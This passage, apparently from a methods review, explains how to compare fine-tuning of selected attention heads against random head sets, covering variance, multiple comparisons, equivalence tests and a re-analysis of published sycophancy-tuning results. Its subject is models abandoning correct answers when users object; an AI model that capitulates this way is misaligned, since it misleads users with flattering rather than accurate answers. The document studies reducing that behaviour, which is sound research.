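These formulas depend on how much random sets vary, which few studies have measured. The clearest figures come from *Inherited Heads*, a study of audio language models that listen to six people speaking in turn. The experiment forces a set of heads to attend to one speaker and counts how often the model then describes what that person said. For one comparison, the tested sets were subsets of each model's 100 selected heads, and the controls were five layer-matched random draws:

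| Model | Heads | Accuracy of the five random draws | Range | Tested set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34 | 0.133, 0.142, 0.150, 0.158, 0.158 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| Ultravox | 29 | 0.008, 0.158, 0.325, 0.383, 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.383 |

On Qwen2-Audio, the random draws have a mean of 0.148 and an SD of 0.011, so the prediction limit is 0.173, and the tested set is far above it. On Ultravox, the mean is 0.305 and the SD is 0.243, so the limit is 0.871. Comparing against a single random draw there could have made the tested set look better by 0.375 or worse by 0.267.

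Larger sets did not reliably reduce the spread. With about twice as many heads, the range fell to 0.258 on Ultravox but rose to 0.158 on Qwen2-Audio. The spread measured in one model or at one set size is therefore a poor predictor of the spread in another model or at another size.

Steering with all 100 selected heads worked correctly on 99% of Ultravox trials. Ten layer-matched random sets of 100 heads averaged 25%, and the best reached 66%. The selected set is 3.3 SDs above the random mean and well beyond the prediction limit of 68%, but its rank *p*-value is 1/11, or 0.091. With so few draws, the rank test would give the same *p*-value for a narrow lead as for a huge one. The prediction limit is more informative in such a case, even though the scores are not quite normally distributed.

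*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar contrast in tests that disable heads. On OLMo 1B, nine random draws scored within about one point of each other. On Pythia 1B, the draw the paper originally used scored 36%, the highest of the nine, and the other eight averaged 8%.

None of these experiments trained the heads. Training lets a badly placed set of heads adapt, so results may vary less across random sets after fine-tuning than under steering. A sycophancy study that fine-tunes heads therefore has to measure the variation across its own random sets.

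### Several metrics or set sizes

A study that measures truthfulness, confidence, arithmetic and coding at three set sizes makes 12 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 46%.

Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest of *k* *p*-values by *k*, the next by *k* − 1, and so on, without letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Three *p*-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 become 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04.

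The correction increases the number of draws a rank test needs. With *k* comparisons, the smallest possible *p*-value must be 0.05/*k* or less. This takes at least 20*k* − 1 draws, which is 39 for two comparisons and 239 for 12. Kadir and Sonntag had 12 settings, so they needed their 250 draws to reach an adjusted *p*-value of 12/251, or 0.048.

A researcher testing several metrics at one set size can use a method that needs fewer draws. The researcher standardizes each metric across all the sets, including the selected one, and keeps each set's best standardized score. Applying the rank formula to those scores tests all the metrics at once, so 19 draws are still enough. A significant result shows that the selected set stands out on at least one metric, but not which one.

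It is simpler to name one main comparison in advance, such as truthfulness with 64 heads, and treat the rest as exploratory. In *Memory or a Clock?*, which compares game-playing agents with and without memory, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) similarly fixed three main comparisons before the runs began. One was never run, but the correction for multiple comparisons still included it.

A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. If the claim is that the selected heads give higher truthfulness and a correction rate that is no lower, testing each part at the 5% level is enough, because one lucky result cannot establish the whole claim.

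### Which set, which seed and which questions

Two random sets can score differently because they contain different heads, because training involves chance (in the order of the data, for example), or because the test uses a limited sample of questions. Studies often report only the last of these, since it needs no extra training. For a truthfulness of 74% on 2,400 questions, the standard error is

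√(0.74 × 0.26 / 2,400) = 0.009, or 0.9 points.

The bootstrap redraws the questions with replacement many times and recomputes the score each time, which estimates how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. Because it uses the same trained models throughout, it doesn't measure how much the score would vary with a different set of 64 heads. With a million questions, the interval would be very narrow even if the study had trained only one random set and that set happened to score unusually well. For this reason, *Inherited Heads* gives no bootstrap interval for a difference between a selected set and a random control.

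Changing the training seed alone can shift scores substantially. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The usual error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points.

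Retraining also misses errors that come from the choice of questions, because every model answers the same ones. If the sample happens to favor the selected heads, it favors them in every run. Knopov and Shvai (2026) point out in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that more runs neither reduce nor reveal this kind of error. A complete analysis therefore needs both retraining and resampling the questions.

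Using the same questions for every model is still best, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect for a test of 164 programming problems. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different if the analysis ignores the pairing, and by about 8 points if it accounts for the pairing. Also averaging repeated answers to each problem lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

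The choice of score also affects the noise. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, about ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate. Scoring each agent only on whether it had learned the task would have required about a hundred pairs. Similarly, a study of sycophancy should compare truthfulness scores rather than count how many sets pass a threshold.

A nested design, in which several seeds belong to each set, can separate all three sources of variation:

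1. Train 19 random sets once each. Suppose the variance of their scores is 25. This includes the effects of both the set and the seed.
2. Choose five of those sets at random and retrain each with two new seeds. Calculate the variance within each set and average the five results. Suppose this gives 4, the seed variance.
3. Subtract to get the set variance, 25 − 4 = 21. If the result is negative, use zero.
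4. Resample the questions, using the same resample for every model, and recompute the margin each time. Suppose the SD of the margin is 0.6 points.

In this invented case, the choice of heads has an SD of 4.6 points and the training seed an SD of 2.0. With one run per random set, the variance of the margin is

Var(*x* − *m*) = (σ²_set + σ²_seed)/*R* + σ²_seed/*n* + σ²_questions.

With *R* = 19 and *n* = 5, the standard error is √(1.32 + 0.80 + 0.36) = 1.57 points. This slightly overstates the uncertainty. Retrained models fail on different questions, so the seed variance already includes some question noise.

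*Beyond statistical significance* (2025) combines seed reruns and bootstrap resampling in the same way. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) instead varies one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each, which would take far too much compute for large models.

Most training runs should use new random sets rather than repeat the same sets with different seeds. With 18 runs, the standard error of the random mean is 1.2 points if each run uses a different set, but 1.9 points if six sets are each trained with three seeds. *GSLM2* (2026) found a comparable pattern in a speech model trained in two stages. Changing the first stage's seed affected the results more than changing the second's, so repeating only the second stage would have missed most of the variation.

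### Measuring the size of the advantage

Even a small margin becomes statistically significant with enough runs, so a study should also report the margin's size, which is easiest to understand in percentage points. A five-point margin in truthfulness means the model keeps 50 more correct answers out of every 1,000 that users challenge.

The share of gain recovered compares the random sets' improvement with the selected set's. If *u* is the untuned model's score,

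share = (*m* − *u*) / (*x* − *u*).

Chen and colleagues' four fifths is the random sets' gain as a share of the selected set's gain. A share of 100% means the selection added nothing, and a higher share means random sets did better. The share is unreliable when the selected set gained little. If that gain is four points with a standard error of two, the results are consistent with a wide range of shares.

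The share of the gain that random heads recover can also hide a useful difference when scores are high. Suppose tuning raises truthfulness from 20% to 94% with random heads and to 97% with selected ones. The random heads recover 96% of the gain, but the selected heads leave half as many abandoned answers (3% instead of 6%).

Another measure is how many random heads it takes to match the selected heads' score. To find it, the researcher trains random sets of several sizes, with a separate learning-rate search for each size. Suppose 64 selected heads score 85%, while random sets average 74% with 64 heads, 82% with 128 and 88% with 256. Since 85% is halfway between the last two scores, interpolating on a logarithmic scale of head count gives 128 × √2, or about 181 random heads, which is 2.8 times the number selected.

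In Llama-2-13B, 64 heads have about 168 million weights and 181 heads have about 474 million. Whether this difference matters depends on the side effects of training more heads. If random sets never reach the target, researchers can report only a lower bound on the number of heads needed, such as "more than 256 heads".

In *Inherited Heads*, steering the top 25 heads on Ultravox gave an accuracy of 0.283, close to the average of 0.250 for 100 random heads, so each selected head had about the same effect as four random ones. This ratio is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different recordings and the random sets varied widely.

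The margin over random sets can be measured in points or in the number of extra random heads needed to match the score. When adding heads improves the score only slowly, a margin of a few points can be equivalent to a large number of heads. Reporting both measures shows whether a developer could get the same benefit by training a larger random set.

### Choosing the smallest margin that matters

The researcher should decide before the experiment how large a margin would be useful, based on the benefits and drawbacks of selection rather than on how noisy the runs turn out to be. One reasonable test is to compare the margin with what a developer could gain without any interpretability work. If doubling the number of random heads adds eight points and does no harm, a three-point advantage from path patching is hardly worth the effort.

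*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set its smallest difference of interest at 5 points when comparing eight similar models. Those models differed from a group the paper calls high-fidelity by 30 to 48 points, so 5 points seemed negligible. The paper also reported results for 3 and 7 points. For sycophancy, 5 points is a sensible starting value, with the results also checked at 3 and 7.

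Reveron-Fonseca required an average difference of at least 15 points in the main comparisons, a significant result, and a confidence interval above zero. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to be above the smallest useful margin. If that margin is 5 points, an interval from 2 to 12 shows that the selection helped, but the benefit may still be smaller than 5 points.

### Showing that selection made no useful difference

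A non-significant margin does not show that selected and random heads train equally well, because the study may have had too few runs to detect a difference. Knopov and Shvai give an example in which two ways of training an image model scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but each had only two runs. Given the noise in the scores, two runs per method would have only about a 3% chance of confirming that the difference was smaller than 0.01, even if the methods were identical. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method.

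They recommend an equivalence test. The researcher fixes a margin *δ* in advance and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods. If the whole interval lies between −*δ* and *δ*, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes, with a 5% error rate.

Suppose the selected heads lead by one point and *δ* is 5. With 19 random sets and five selected runs, the standard error is 1.45 points and the interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5. This lies within ±*δ*, so the selection made no useful difference on these questions. With five random sets and two selected runs, the same lead gives an interval from −4.4 to 6.4, which includes zero and extends past *δ*. Researchers should then report that they found neither an advantage nor an equivalence.

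If the upper end of the interval is below 5 points, the selected heads have no useful advantage, even if the lower end shows that they might be much worse. An interval from −1.5 to 3.5 would support equivalence for any *δ* above 3.5 points, but not for a *δ* of 3. A study would need about 50 random sets and eight selected runs to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence within 3 points, assuming the same SDs and no true difference.

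Even a convincing tie with the random-set average does not show that all heads are interchangeable. If random sets range from 65% to 83%, the choice of heads clearly matters, and the ranking did not identify the good ones. If random sets all score within a point or two of each other, any ranking would make little difference at that set size.

### A complete example

Suppose the untuned model scores 20% on truthfulness. The selected heads average 85% over five seeds, with an SD of 2 points. Nineteen layer-matched random sets average 74%, with an SD of 5 points, and the best scores 83%. The researcher has named truthfulness as the main metric and 5 points as the smallest useful margin. Noise from the test questions adds 0.6 points to the uncertainty, as before.

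| Question | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the selected set beat the average random set? | 85 − 74 = 11 points, 95% interval about 8 to 14 | Yes, clearly |
| Is the advantage large enough to be useful? | The whole interval is above 5 points | Yes |
| Is the selected set above the prediction limit? | 74 + 1.78 × 5 = 82.9% | Yes, by 2.1 points |
| Does it beat nearly all random sets by rank? | (0 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.05 | Yes, but only just |
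| How much of the gain do random sets recover? | (74 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 54/65 | 83%, interval about 79% to 87% |

The selection was useful, but most of the improvement would have happened without it. Random heads account for 54 of the 65 points gained, and the selection added the other 11.

The evidence that the ranking itself works is weaker than the evidence that the selected heads are above average. If a twentieth random set scored 86%, the rank *p*-value would rise to 2/21, or 0.095. Correcting the current *p*-value for a second metric would also raise it above 0.05. Running another 20 random sets would test the ranking better than running more seeds for the selected heads. If none of the 39 random sets beat the selected set, the *p*-value would be 0.025.

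Some of the best random set's score probably comes from a lucky seed. Based on the variances from the nested design, the set would be expected to score 74 + (21/25) × 9, or about 81.6%, if retrained. A developer who trained 19 random sets and kept the best would still get within a few points of the selected heads, but only after 19 training runs.

The main comparison takes 24 runs, five for the selected heads and 19 for the random sets. Trying five learning rates on the selected set and on three extra random sets adds 20 runs, bringing the total to 44. Retraining five random sets with two new seeds each brings the total to 54. To estimate how many random heads would match the selected ones, the researcher could also train five random sets at each of two larger sizes, for a total of 64 runs before any further learning-rate search.

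## Why ablation and steering tests cannot replace a training comparison

Training 20 random sets takes a lot of compute, so researchers often check a selection with lighter tests, such as the knockout test (also called an ablation test) or the steering test. The steering test overrides what the components output or attend to, to increase or reduce the behaviour. Neither test changes any weights, so both take little enough compute to run on hundreds of random sets.

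Ablation measures necessity, which is whether the behaviour weakens when a set of model components is removed. Steering measures steerability, which is whether overriding the set's activations shifts the behaviour. A training comparison measures trainability, which is whether changing the set's weights improves the behaviour without harming much else. A set can have any one of these properties without the others, and only trainability bears directly on localized fine-tuning.

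### An example with a redundant route

Suppose three heads decide whether a model apologises when the user objects. Heads A and B are in early layers, and each adds 1 to a score when it detects an objection. Head C is in a late layer and adds 0. The model apologises if the score is at least 1. After an objection the score is 2, so the model always apologises.

If a researcher disables only A, the score is still 1 because B also contributes to it, and the model still apologises. Disabling both A and B stops the apology, while disabling C changes nothing. With steering, forcing A to output −2 lowers the score to −1, and forcing C to output −2 lowers it to 0. Either change stops the apology, even though C played no part in producing it.

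Now suppose the training data reward the model for keeping right answers and admitting wrong ones. A and B come before the model has computed whether its answer was right, so they can only learn to suppress every apology, which makes the model stubborn. C can learn to output −2 when the answer was right and 0 when it was wrong, which is the desired behaviour.

| Set | Knockout | Steering to −2 | Training |
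|---|---|---|---|
| A | Still apologises | Stops apologising | Learns to suppress every apology |
| A and B | Stops apologising | Stops apologising | Learns to suppress every apology |
| C | Still apologises | Stops apologising | Learns when to apologise |

A researcher who chose heads by knockout would train A and B and miss the best head. A head can also be necessary for the behaviour without being steerable. It might act as a gate that is already fully open, so closing it stops the behaviour but opening it wider has no effect.

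### Visual heads: necessary, but no better than random at steering

Kadir and Sonntag ran ablation and steering tests on the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They ranked heads by how much attention each sent to the part of an image that a question was about. They obtained 12 sets of 100 heads by varying the question type, the images and the tokens whose attention they counted. Each set contained about 9% of the model's heads.

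The necessity test blocked a set of attention heads from attending to the image while the model answered a question with four options about a photograph. The score was the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop in that probability for a photograph that showed none of the options. In one run, blocking a selected set lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 when the photograph showed the answer and raised it by 0.013 when the photograph showed none of the options, for a score of 0.125. Blocking 400 random heads gave a score of 0.025.

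Two of the 12 sets stood out, with necessity scores higher than those of all 250 layer-matched random sets and 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above the random average. Both came from rankings that used the attention of the question's own words, in prompts such as "Find the truck."

The steering test used a grid of four photographs. Kadir and Sonntag forced a set of heads to attend to the photograph that matched the right answer, then to a wrong one, and recorded the difference in the right answer's probability. The set that was 19.2 standard deviations above random on necessity produced a difference of 0.148, while its layer-matched random sets averaged 0.147. For each of the 12 selected sets, two or more of its 20 random sets steered at least as well.

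This may say more about the strength of the steering than about the heads. The method adds a number *β* to a head's attention logits for the target photograph and subtracts it for the rest of the image. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the logit, so the target gains on the rest of the image by a factor of

e^(2*β*).

At *β* = 3, the factor is about 400. The main experiments used *β* = 10,000, the default in earlier work, at which the head attends only to the target. Perhaps random heads steered so well because this setting makes any head read from a single photograph, whatever it did before.

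A small pilot supports that reading. With *β* = 3, the two most necessary sets scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Each selected set beat all five of its random sets. A third selected set also beat all five of its random sets, scoring 0.308 against their average of −0.134, even though blocking it had no detectable effect in the main necessity test. This would mean that a set can be steerable without being necessary, but five random draws are too few to establish that.

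Kadir and Sonntag did not train any heads, so their results don't show how trainable the heads are. They found that blocking 400 random heads had a fifth of the effect of blocking 100 selected ones, but that gap can't be assumed to carry over to training. When Zhang trained heads in the same model to match points between images, layer-matched random sets recovered about 88% of the selected set's gain. The comparison is loose because the heads and tasks differed, but random heads can evidently fall far short of selected heads in one kind of test and nearly match them in another.

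### Redundancy among sycophancy heads

Research on sycophancy has a counterpart to the redundant route in the example. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave the open model Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure. They used system prompts to assign it the role of someone who wanted harmony, someone who wanted approval, someone who feared conflict, or a neutral person. They then disabled attention heads and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after.

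With the harmony-seeking persona, the effects of disabling six important heads one at a time added up to 0.032, but disabling all six together had an effect of only 0.006. Jain and colleagues conclude that the heads compensate for one another almost entirely. Two other heads, 3 and 9 of layer 22, had a joint effect of 0.032, which is larger than the 0.018 sum of their separate effects.

Compensation may not be the only explanation. Disabling heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 together had an effect of 0.004, less than the 0.011 for head 11 alone. A backup head could explain why the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, but here disabling head 10 as well seems to have undone some of the disturbance, possibly because the two heads partly cancel each other's outputs.

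Single-head scores don't reliably predict what a group of heads does. SPT's ranking could miss both heads in a redundant pair, and its cumulative knockout test helps only for groups of heads taken in ranked order.

Redundancy should be less of a problem for training. In a knockout test, a backup head hides the contribution of the disabled one. During training, the backup keeps running and its output affects the loss, so gradient descent can adjust the trained head to outweigh it, as A could outweigh B in the example. So a head that seems unnecessary in a knockout test may still be a good one to train.

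Jain and colleagues also found that adding directions to the model's residual stream can induce a behaviour even when removing them hardly weakens it. The directions they used distinguished each persona from the neutral one. Adding eight of them during a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift towards the approval-seeking persona, but removing 32 while the model was playing that persona had less than 1% of the effect of disabling the whole layer's output. For the harmony-seeking persona, the figures were 86% and 6%, though the 86% is an average over situations with very different results.

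These experiments are quite different from the "Are you sure?" test because the model was playing a role, and the situations often had no single correct answer to abandon. Jain and colleagues also have not yet tested whether the directions can steer a prompt from one kind of sycophancy to another.

### Heads chosen by a probe

Genadi and colleagues steered the heads in which a linear probe best detected sycophancy. The probe shows only that a head carries information about sycophancy, and later layers may not use that information.

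Jain and colleagues found that head 12 of layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other head when the model played a sycophantic persona, but disabling it barely changed the output. Disabling head 7 of layer 30 had the effect most specific to sycophancy, although that head had not stood out on any of their six measures based on attention and output size.

Steering is a stronger test than probing because it changes the model's output. If steering the best-probed heads works, it shows that they can push the model away from sycophancy. To show that the probe ranking helped, a researcher would also have to steer the same number of random heads. Each random head should have a direction from its own probe, because a direction learned on one head's output has no clear meaning in another's. The comparison should also cover several steering strengths, because strength mattered so much for the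 visual heads.

Genadi and colleagues compared the attention patterns of the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy and the 32 with the lowest. That comparison does not show whether the highest-scoring heads steer better than random ones. Even if they did, we would still not know whether they were also better to train, because steering adds a direction the researcher has already found, while training has to find a weight change that works across many dialogues.

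### Locations found before training

Researchers who edit facts in language models ran into a similar problem with causal tracing, a method that corrupts a prompt, restores the model's internal activations piece by piece, and looks for the places where restoring them brings back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) reported that causal tracing gave no useful guidance on which MLP layer to edit to change a fact.

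*Navigating by Old Maps* addresses the same question for fine-tuning. It uses circuit discovery, which disables connections between components and keeps the ones that affect the output most. A component here is a single weight matrix, such as one head's query matrix. For each of five tasks, the researchers trained either the 800 components in the circuit, 800 random ones with the same split between attention and MLPs, or all of Mistral-7B. They mixed in science questions to preserve an existing skill.

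Training 800 components worked better than training everything, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random set. The paper suggests that having fewer trainable parameters made the task easier to optimize.

The researchers then varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000 on the arithmetic task. Training the circuit worked best at about 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80% of the total. At that size, a random set would share nearly 80% of its components with the circuit, and training either set is close to full fine-tuning. Across all sizes, accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with the circuit and from 72% to 75% with random components.

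This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit from selection, but the arithmetic test was not sensitive. According to the paper, accuracy in the main arithmetic comparison never rose above its level before tuning, so there was no gain that better selection could have increased. The paper also gives representative results from five seeds and no spread over random sets, so differences of one or two points are impossible to judge.

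According to the paper, the tie occurred because training moves the circuit. During full fine-tuning, the importance of connections changed much more in attention than in the MLPs. It changed even on examples the model had answered perfectly before training.

If that explanation is right, selection should work better for tasks that depend mostly on MLPs. The researchers tested this by making the model forget either biological facts, which they associate with MLPs, or a pattern-copying skill that depends on attention. For the facts, the circuit scored 73.6% on forgetting, compared with 71.6% for random components. For the skill, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%. Selection helped more with the facts, as predicted, but the two-point advantage is small.

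They also chose the arithmetic components from a fully fine-tuned model and then trained those components in the original model, which worked substantially better than using the original circuit. The choice of components can evidently matter even when a circuit found before training is no better than chance. By this reasoning, O'Brien and colleagues' method of choosing MLP neurons should do somewhat better than SPT.

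### Predicting which components will matter

A full training run just to choose what to train would defeat the purpose. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict the result from a very short one. All three also worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*. They first tune the model on 1% of the data at 1% of the normal learning rate, which gives a small weight change Δ. They then estimate each component's effect on the output after a change *K* times as large:

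predicted effect = *E*(*θ*) + ½[*S*(*θ*) + *S*(*θ* + *K*Δ)] × *K*Δ.

*E*(*θ*) is the component's effect in the untuned model, and *S* is the rate at which that effect changes as the weights change. The predicted change is the average of the rates at the start and end of the path, multiplied by the distance *K*. For example, if a component's effect starts at 0.1 and grows by 0.02 per step at the start and 0.04 per step 20 steps later, its predicted effect is 0.1 + 0.03 × 20 = 0.7. Since nobody knows in advance how far training will go, the prediction is averaged over ten values of *K*.

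They compared this ranking with several alternatives on Mistral-7B, each time training the top 20% of individual weights. These are the accuracies on true/false logic and arithmetic:

| Weights trained | Logic | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 69.3% | 15.7% |
| Random 20% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Top 20% in the untuned model | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Top 20% after the short run | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Top 20% by prediction | 98.5% | 98.8% |

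The ranking from the untuned model was slightly worse than random on logic but 12 points better on arithmetic. A selection made before training can therefore be useful, contrary to the strongest reading of *Navigating by Old Maps*. The predicted ranking beat the random set by 55 points on arithmetic.

That margin is probably too large. The arithmetic questions had seven options, so guessing would score about 14%. Full fine-tuning scored only 15.7%, so it evidently taught the model almost nothing. Chen, Zhu and Wang used the same learning rate and three passes through the data for every method, and these settings may also have lowered the random set's score. In a second version, which put LoRA adapters on every component and gave higher ranks to the more important ones, random allocation scored 76.4% on arithmetic, the untuned ranking 83.5% and the predicted ranking 100%. A learning-rate search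 for each method might narrow these gaps further.

It is also unclear whether the prediction works by finding the future circuit. On four other tasks, Chen, Zhu and Wang listed the 50 most important components after full fine-tuning. The top 50 in the untuned ranking included 9 to 12 of them, and the top 50 in the predicted ranking included 14 to 18. Chance would give fewer than one, but even the predicted ranking left out about two thirds of the list. The ranking made after the short run included only 9 to 11, no more than the untuned ranking, yet training the components it selected worked much better on arithmetic.

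A simpler explanation is that the better rankings use information about training. For the top-ranked components, the part of the formula that depends on training was at least ten times as large as *E*(*θ*), the effect in the untuned model. The method may work mainly because, like a ranking by gradient size, it favors parameters that the training data would change a lot.

### The best case for selecting components that carry the behaviour

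Defenders of localization can reply that training should still be easier in the heads that most influence sycophancy, because those heads need to change less than others. Smaller weight changes would probably leave other abilities more intact, unless those abilities also depend heavily on the same heads.

Training the components might also generalize better. In the example, C learned to block the apology by training on dialogues in which the user asked, "Are you sure?" If a user objected in different words, A and B might still detect the objection while C failed to block the apology. Training the heads that detect every kind of objection could change the response to all of them, provided those heads were in late enough layers to use information about whether the answer was right.

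This reply has little direct evidence behind it so far. Mytsyk and colleagues' tuned model did poorly under a different instruction format, which suggests that it generalizes poorly, but tuning random heads might have produced even worse results. Chen, Zhu and Wang found that selections from the untuned model fell off sharply as arithmetic problems got harder. Their predicted selections held up better, so the reply may be right about some components but wrong about how to find them.

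To test the claim about a shorter path, a researcher could measure how far the weights move before the selected and random heads reach the same truthfulness. If the claim is right, the selected heads should move less and cause less KL divergence on ordinary text. To test generalization, the researcher could train on one form of objection and evaluate on others, such as naming a wrong alternative or claiming expertise. Suppose the selected and random heads both reached 80% truthfulness on the trained objection. If the selected heads then scored 70% on the new objections and the random sets averaged 55%, that would be good evidence that the selection helped the model generalize. If both fell to 60%, it would not have helped.

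A further experiment could check whether ablation and steering tests predict trainability. Purely random sets may be too similar for this, since their necessity scores in the visual-head study were all close to zero. A better design would use sets of 64 heads that contain 0, 16, 32 or 48 of the selected heads, with layer-matched random heads filling the remaining places. Five draws of each kind give 20 sets. The researcher would measure each set's necessity and steerability, train it, and calculate how strongly each score correlates with truthfulness after training.

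With 20 sets, a correlation of about 0.44 would be significant at the 5% level. Strong correlations in several models would justify using ablation or steering to screen sets before training them. If truthfulness hardly changed as the number of selected heads rose from 0 to 48, path patching might still show where the untuned model's apologies come from, but it would be a poor way to choose which heads to train.

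## What the published sycophancy experiments show against random controls

As of December 2026, only one published experiment appears to have trained random components against sycophancy and compared them with selected ones. Chen and colleagues ran it as part of their 2024 SPT study, training five random sets of 64 heads in Llama-2-13B. Later studies of localized tuning either had no random set or disabled random heads without training them.

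### Five random sets in Llama-2-13B

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results as percentages. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five random sets.

| Heads trained | Confidence | Truthfulness | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 18.89 | 48.96 | 30.34 | 41 |
| Top 8 | 23.84 | 37.51 | 48.49 | 36.52 | 36 |
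| Top 16 | 55.24 | 69.00 | 48.77 | 44.41 | 21 |
| Top 32 | 70.23 | 76.77 | 48.18 | 45.38 | 16 |
| Top 48 | 70.16 | 83.01 | 47.79 | 46.52 | 13 |
| Top 64 | 71.92 | 86.72 | 46.99 | 47.55 | 13 |
| Random 64 | 60.11 ± 7.37 | 74.05 ± 4.73 | 49.49 ± 0.36 | 45.90 ± 1.44 | 18 |

The paper does not report correction rates, but they can be calculated from the other columns. With the top 64 heads trained, the model kept 86.72% of its correct first answers, which contribute 46.99 × 0.8672 = 40.75 points to its final accuracy. The other 6.80 points must come from corrected mistakes. Since 53.01% of the first answers were wrong, the correction rate is 6.80/53.01, or 13%.

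The random sets recovered most of the selected set's gain on both sycophancy scores:

- truthfulness: (74.05 − 18.89) / (86.72 − 18.89) = 55.16/67.83 = 81%
- confidence: (60.11 − 0.08) / (71.92 − 0.08) = 60.03/71.84 = 84%

On accuracy after the challenge, they recovered 90%. A user who objected to every answer would get the right final answer 47.6% of the time with the selected heads and 45.9% of the time with random heads. This gap is much smaller than the gap in truthfulness because the random-head models got more questions right at the start and corrected more of their mistakes.

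The selected heads score 12.7 points higher on truthfulness than the average random set. The standard error of the random sets' mean is 4.73/√5, or 2.1 points. The selected set's score also varies with the training seed, but Chen and colleagues don't report by how much. If its standard deviation over seeds were 2 points, the standard error of the margin would be 2.9 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 21 points.

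Larger seed noise would probably not overturn this result. The spread among the random sets already includes seed noise, so the selected set's seed standard deviation should be no more than about 4.7 points, unless selected heads are noisier to train. With a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the truthfulness margin is still 2.4 standard errors, above the 2.1 required by a one-sided test with five draws, but the confidence margin is only 1.5. The evidence that the selected heads beat the average random set on truthfulness is therefore fairly good, but whether the advantage exceeds 5 points is less certain.

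The selected set scores 2.7 standard deviations above the random mean on truthfulness and 1.6 above it on confidence. With only five random draws, the prediction limit for judging a set better than nearly all random sets is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is 85.1% for truthfulness and 77.3% for confidence. The selected set exceeds the truthfulness limit by 1.6 percentage points and falls 5.4 points short of the confidence limit.

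The pass on truthfulness is fragile. If Chen and colleagues calculated the standard deviation by dividing by five instead of four, as some software does by default, the limit rises to 86.4% and the lead shrinks to 0.3 points. Retraining the same 64 heads with another seed could easily change the score by more than 0.3 points. The *p*-value is about 0.035, and correcting for the two sycophancy scores doubles it to 0.07.

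The paper does not list the five random scores, but their mean and standard deviation limit how high any of them could be. The highest of *R* scores with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* can be at most

*m* + *s*(*R* − 1)/√*R* = 74.05 + 4.73 × 4/√5 = 82.5.

The selected heads must therefore have done better than all five random sets on truthfulness, but their rank *p*-value is still 1/6 (0.167), the lowest possible with five draws. On confidence the bound is 73.3%, so one random set may have done better than the selected heads.

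Training another 14 random sets would have taken about three hours, since SPT trained for 240 steps of 32 dialogues at 9.7 dialogues per second, or about 13 minutes per run. If none of those sets had beaten the selected set, the rank *p*-value would have fallen to 0.05. The study also covered six other models but trained no random heads in any of them.

Chen and colleagues interpret the spread among the random sets as a sign that only correctly chosen heads improve the model consistently. But that spread comes from five sets, whose results vary partly because they contain different heads. The result for the selected heads comes from a single set with no reported spread, so the two are not comparable.

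### How many selected heads match 64 random ones

The random sets' average truthfulness falls between the scores for the top 16 and top 32 heads. By interpolation on a logarithmic scale of head count, the random sets match about 25 selected heads on truthfulness and 20 on confidence. Matching the selected heads therefore took roughly two and a half to three times as many random ones.

That considerably reduces the number of trained weights, but the reduction may matter little to a developer who can train 64 heads anyway. Chen and colleagues trained random sets at only one size, so they did not measure how many random heads are needed to reach 86.7% truthfulness, which would be a more useful figure. Results for random sets of 8 or 16 heads would also help, because the selected heads' scores were still rising steeply at those sizes.

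### Other possible reasons for the margin

The random heads came from the whole model, so the 12.7-point difference may partly reflect which layers the selected heads were in. Genadi and colleagues found that the heads most informative about sycophancy in Gemma-3 were mainly in the middle layers. If SPT's heads are similarly concentrated, layer-matched random sets might score higher than 74%.

Unequal tuning is another possibility. Chen and colleagues do not report a separate learning-rate search for the random heads. Without one, the comparison could have favoured the selected heads, but the effect cannot be estimated from the paper.

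The training dialogues may help explain why random heads did so well. Whether the first answer was right or wrong, the assistant's reply begins with a stock phrase such as "Allow me to explain my answer further," then explains the correct answer, and then either stands by its first answer or apologises for it. The model can therefore learn to work through the question again before deciding whether to concede. The frozen weights already contain most of what it needs to do this, so almost any 64 heads may be enough to learn the format.

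The ranking also measured something slightly different from what the training taught. Path patching compared the opening words "Apologies" and "Yes", but none of the stock phrases in the training data begins with either word.

Training on these dialogues lowered the model's correction rate from 41% to 13% with the selected heads and to 18% with the random ones. Some of this drop is harmless, because the untuned model readily abandoned its answers, including 81% of the correct ones, and would sometimes have reached the right one by chance. The gap between 13% and 18% mostly reflects the difference in truthfulness. Interpolating between the top 16 and top 32 heads gives a correction rate of 17.9% at the random sets' truthfulness, which nearly matches the random sets' actual rate. There is no sign that tuning the selected heads better teaches the model when to give way.

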